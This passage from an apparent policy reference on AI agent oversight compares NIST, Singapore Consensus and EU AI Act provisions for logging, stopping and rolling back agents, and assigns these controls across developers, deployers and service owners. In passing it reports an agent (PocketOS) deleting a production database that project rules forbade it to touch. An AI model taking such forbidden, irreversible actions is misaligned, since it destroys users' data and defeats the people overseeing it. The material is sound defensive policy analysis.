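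The PocketOS deletion seems to fit this definition, since nobody had asked for it and the project's rules prohibited it. It is less clear whether Anthropic's example of the deleted emails fits, because the user told the agent to delete emails and the agent misunderstood which ones.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, software that enforces it automatically, and a way to block or terminate an agent quickly. According to Johnson, the agencies also ask executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, and warn against relying only on other AI systems to monitor an agent. However, Chris Painter, the president of the testing organization METR, told Congress that the leading companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

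The guidance also has a recovery stage, but its only practice is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes, which does not cover repairing what the agent changed. The agencies do list clean recovery baselines (known good copies to return to) and drills of recovery plans among the established preparations.

In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments due by 18 December. The draft focuses on attackers, so it is more relevant to protecting inputs than to repairing an agent's own mistakes.

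### The Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) covers recovery in more detail. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies and government safety institutes. Its main report sets research priorities, and a companion report proposes ten principles for managing agents, including limiting an agent's access, testing it before release and making its decisions understandable.

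For each principle, the companion report divides the work between those who build agents and those who deploy them, and often gives tasks to others such as cloud platforms. These are the duties under the four principles closest to the controls in this reference:

| Principle | Agent developer | Deployer | Shared duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditability (people can reconstruct what the agent did) | Builds logs of inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, and a way for users to inspect them | Configures and protects the logs, and sets alerts | Whoever coordinates several agents keeps their records coherent |
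| Runtime assurance (the agent still behaves as it did when approved) | Builds memory checkpoints that allow rollback | Sets policies for keeping, accessing and rolling back memory | Monitoring runs independently of the agent |
| Interruptibility (people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse what the agent does) | Builds stop controls outside the agent's reasoning loop | Decides how serious a problem has to be to trigger them | Whoever controls the execution environment reverts the agent's effects when necessary |
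| Human oversight (people decide at defined points) | Builds ways for the agent to pause and ask | Chooses the kind of oversight to suit each action's risk and reversibility | Whoever coordinates several agents maintains oversight across them |

The reasoning that developers should log includes plans the agent rejected, whereas Agent Flight Recorder leaves reasoning out.

The duty to revert effects is the most useful entry in the table because it makes someone responsible for repairing the damage as well as halting the agent. But it's ambiguous when an agent acts on another company's systems. The PocketOS agent ran in Cursor, while the database was on Railway's servers. If the "execution environment" is where the agent runs, the duty fell on someone who couldn't restore anything. If it is where the deletion took effect, the duty fell on Railway, which had the copy. The second reading makes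 more sense, but Bengio and colleagues say only that the responsible party may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. They treat cloud platforms mainly as hosts for agents and give the owner of an outside service no separate role.

The companion report also surveys other frameworks. Singapore's media and technology regulator recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and for any others the user specifies. A Chinese standards committee calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous systems. Two research organizations, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, make the clearest call for reversal, arguing that stopping an agent isn't enough and that undo mechanisms should be mandatory.

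The Consensus is not binding, and Bengio and colleagues call the companion report's findings exploratory. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act creates legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12, as Bengio and colleagues quote it, requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system, intervene or halt it with a "stop" button, and "disregard, override or reverse the output".

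Suppose a company uses an agent to screen 800 job applicants. The agent rejects 600 and starts sending rejection emails. After 250 have gone out, a recruiter notices that the agent misread a requirement. The log shows who received an email, the stop button blocks the other 350, and the recruiter can override all 600 decisions. But 250 people have already been told they didn't get the job, and some may accept another offer before the correction arrives.

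The agent might also have deleted the rejected applicants' files, and a complete log and a working stop button wouldn't bring them back if nobody had saved a copy. The phrase "reverse the output" comes closest to a duty of rollback, but it gives a person the power to reverse a decision and doesn't require the company to save the state that a reversal would need. Other laws fill part of this gap. For example, Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lists the ability to restore access to personal data after an incident among appropriate security measures.

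The AI Act's duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the postponement covers all of Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. This includes Articles 12 and 14, which are in section 2.

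Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish technical standards. A company that follows a published standard will be presumed to comply with the law. The standards may therefore matter as much as the law's articles, because they can specify what a log must contain or what a stop button must stop. A sensible standard would rule out a button like Crewroom's, which reported that a command had been aborted while the command kept running.

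These duties depend on what a system is used for, so they don't cover general-purpose agents as a class. A coding agent that tidies a car rental firm's database would probably fall outside them, even after December 2027. If a company uses a general office assistant to rank job applicants, the duties could apply to that use, even if the assistant's developer hadn't planned for it. A separate EU code of practice commits providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to keep assessing and mitigating the models' overall risks after release, but it doesn't give customers a log of what a particular agent did or a copy of what it deleted.

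### How detailed should the rules be?

Some of NIST's respondents want guidance to set specific minimum requirements. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others argue that every agent needs at least one layer of fixed rules enforced outside the model. They don't count training a model to refuse as a control, and the success of adaptive attacks on published defenses supports their view. Researchers at Princeton proposed shared reliability tests and argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% reliable. For an agent that does 300 tasks a day, 99.9% would leave a failure to repair about every three days, and 99.999% would still leave roughly one a year.

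Anthropic warns that overly prescriptive rules could lock in designs before anyone knows which work best. Coding agents, browser agents and teams of agents need different controls, and developers are still trying out ways to build them. For example, a rule requiring approval prompts might have made companies keep asking people to approve every action even after evidence showed that people approve nearly everything. Anthropic would prefer that NIST work on shared definitions and measurement methods.

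Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in flexible rules, but the risk it describes is real. Its position is also awkward because it says that the harness and the environment determine how much damage a failure does, yet it advises NIST to be cautious about controls in the product, which it considers hard to standardize from outside. It does support NIST guidance for tool builders on what secure defaults look like, and that guidance would address some of the same problems.

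Trade associations also want guidance to stay voluntary. ACT, which represents app developers, warns that rules written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small firms. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that guidance would stay voluntary in practice in the long run. They expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to adopt it too. If they are right, a vague standard would be a problem, because a company could follow it and still have no usable backup.

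Rules could also specify a result and let companies choose how to achieve it. For example, a rule might require a company whose agents can delete customer records to be able to restore them within four hours, and to test this every month. The company could comply by using database logs, snapshots or a delay before deletion. This approach would answer much of Anthropic's objection, but less of ACT's, since small firms would still have to pay for the copies and tests. A restoration rule also wouldn't help if an agent leaked a salary table, so actions that disclose information would need a rule about what must happen before them.

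### Who can supply each control

No single company can supply everything such a rule would need. Each party can do only what its own software and records allow:

| Control | Model developer | Harness developer | Deployer | Owner of the affected service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Keeps copies of calls to the model | Builds the trace | Protects the trace and decides how long to keep it | Logs each request and its credential |
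| Gating | Trains the model to ask before irreversible actions | Builds the permission checks | Sets the rules and approves calls | Issues narrow tokens and asks for confirmation |
| Staging | Little | Provides copies and a queue for messages | Decides what has to wait | Delays deletions or accepts provisional changes |
| Stopping | Can cut off access to the model | Builds a stop that also kills running commands | Decides when to use it | Revokes tokens |
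| Rollback | Little | Saves local files before edits | Keeps and tests its own backups | Keeps earlier versions and lets customers restore them |
| Compensation | Little | Matches actions with ones that offset them | Pays, and informs the people affected | Offers refunds and cancellations, and recognizes repeated requests |

One company may appear in several columns, as Anthropic does with Claude and Claude Code. The model developer has a smaller role once an action has run. A better model might not have deleted Crane's database, but after the deletion, restoring it required a copy held by someone else.

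One party's actions can also undermine another's controls. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for signing in to online services, told NIST that the most pressing threat to agent systems is people sharing their own passwords and access tokens with agents. Every audit log then records the agent's actions as the person's, so even a perfect log at the service is of little use until the deployer gives the agent its own credentials.

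Before connecting an agent to a service, a deployer can check some of this, including whether the service offers tokens limited to certain operations, whether deletions through the API can be undone, and who provides support on weekends. If these protections are inadequate, the deployer can keep its own copies of the data elsewhere or withhold the agent's permission to delete. But only the service's owner can change how deletion works. When Railway extended its deletion delay to the API, the change covered customers' API deletions regardless of which model or harness they used.
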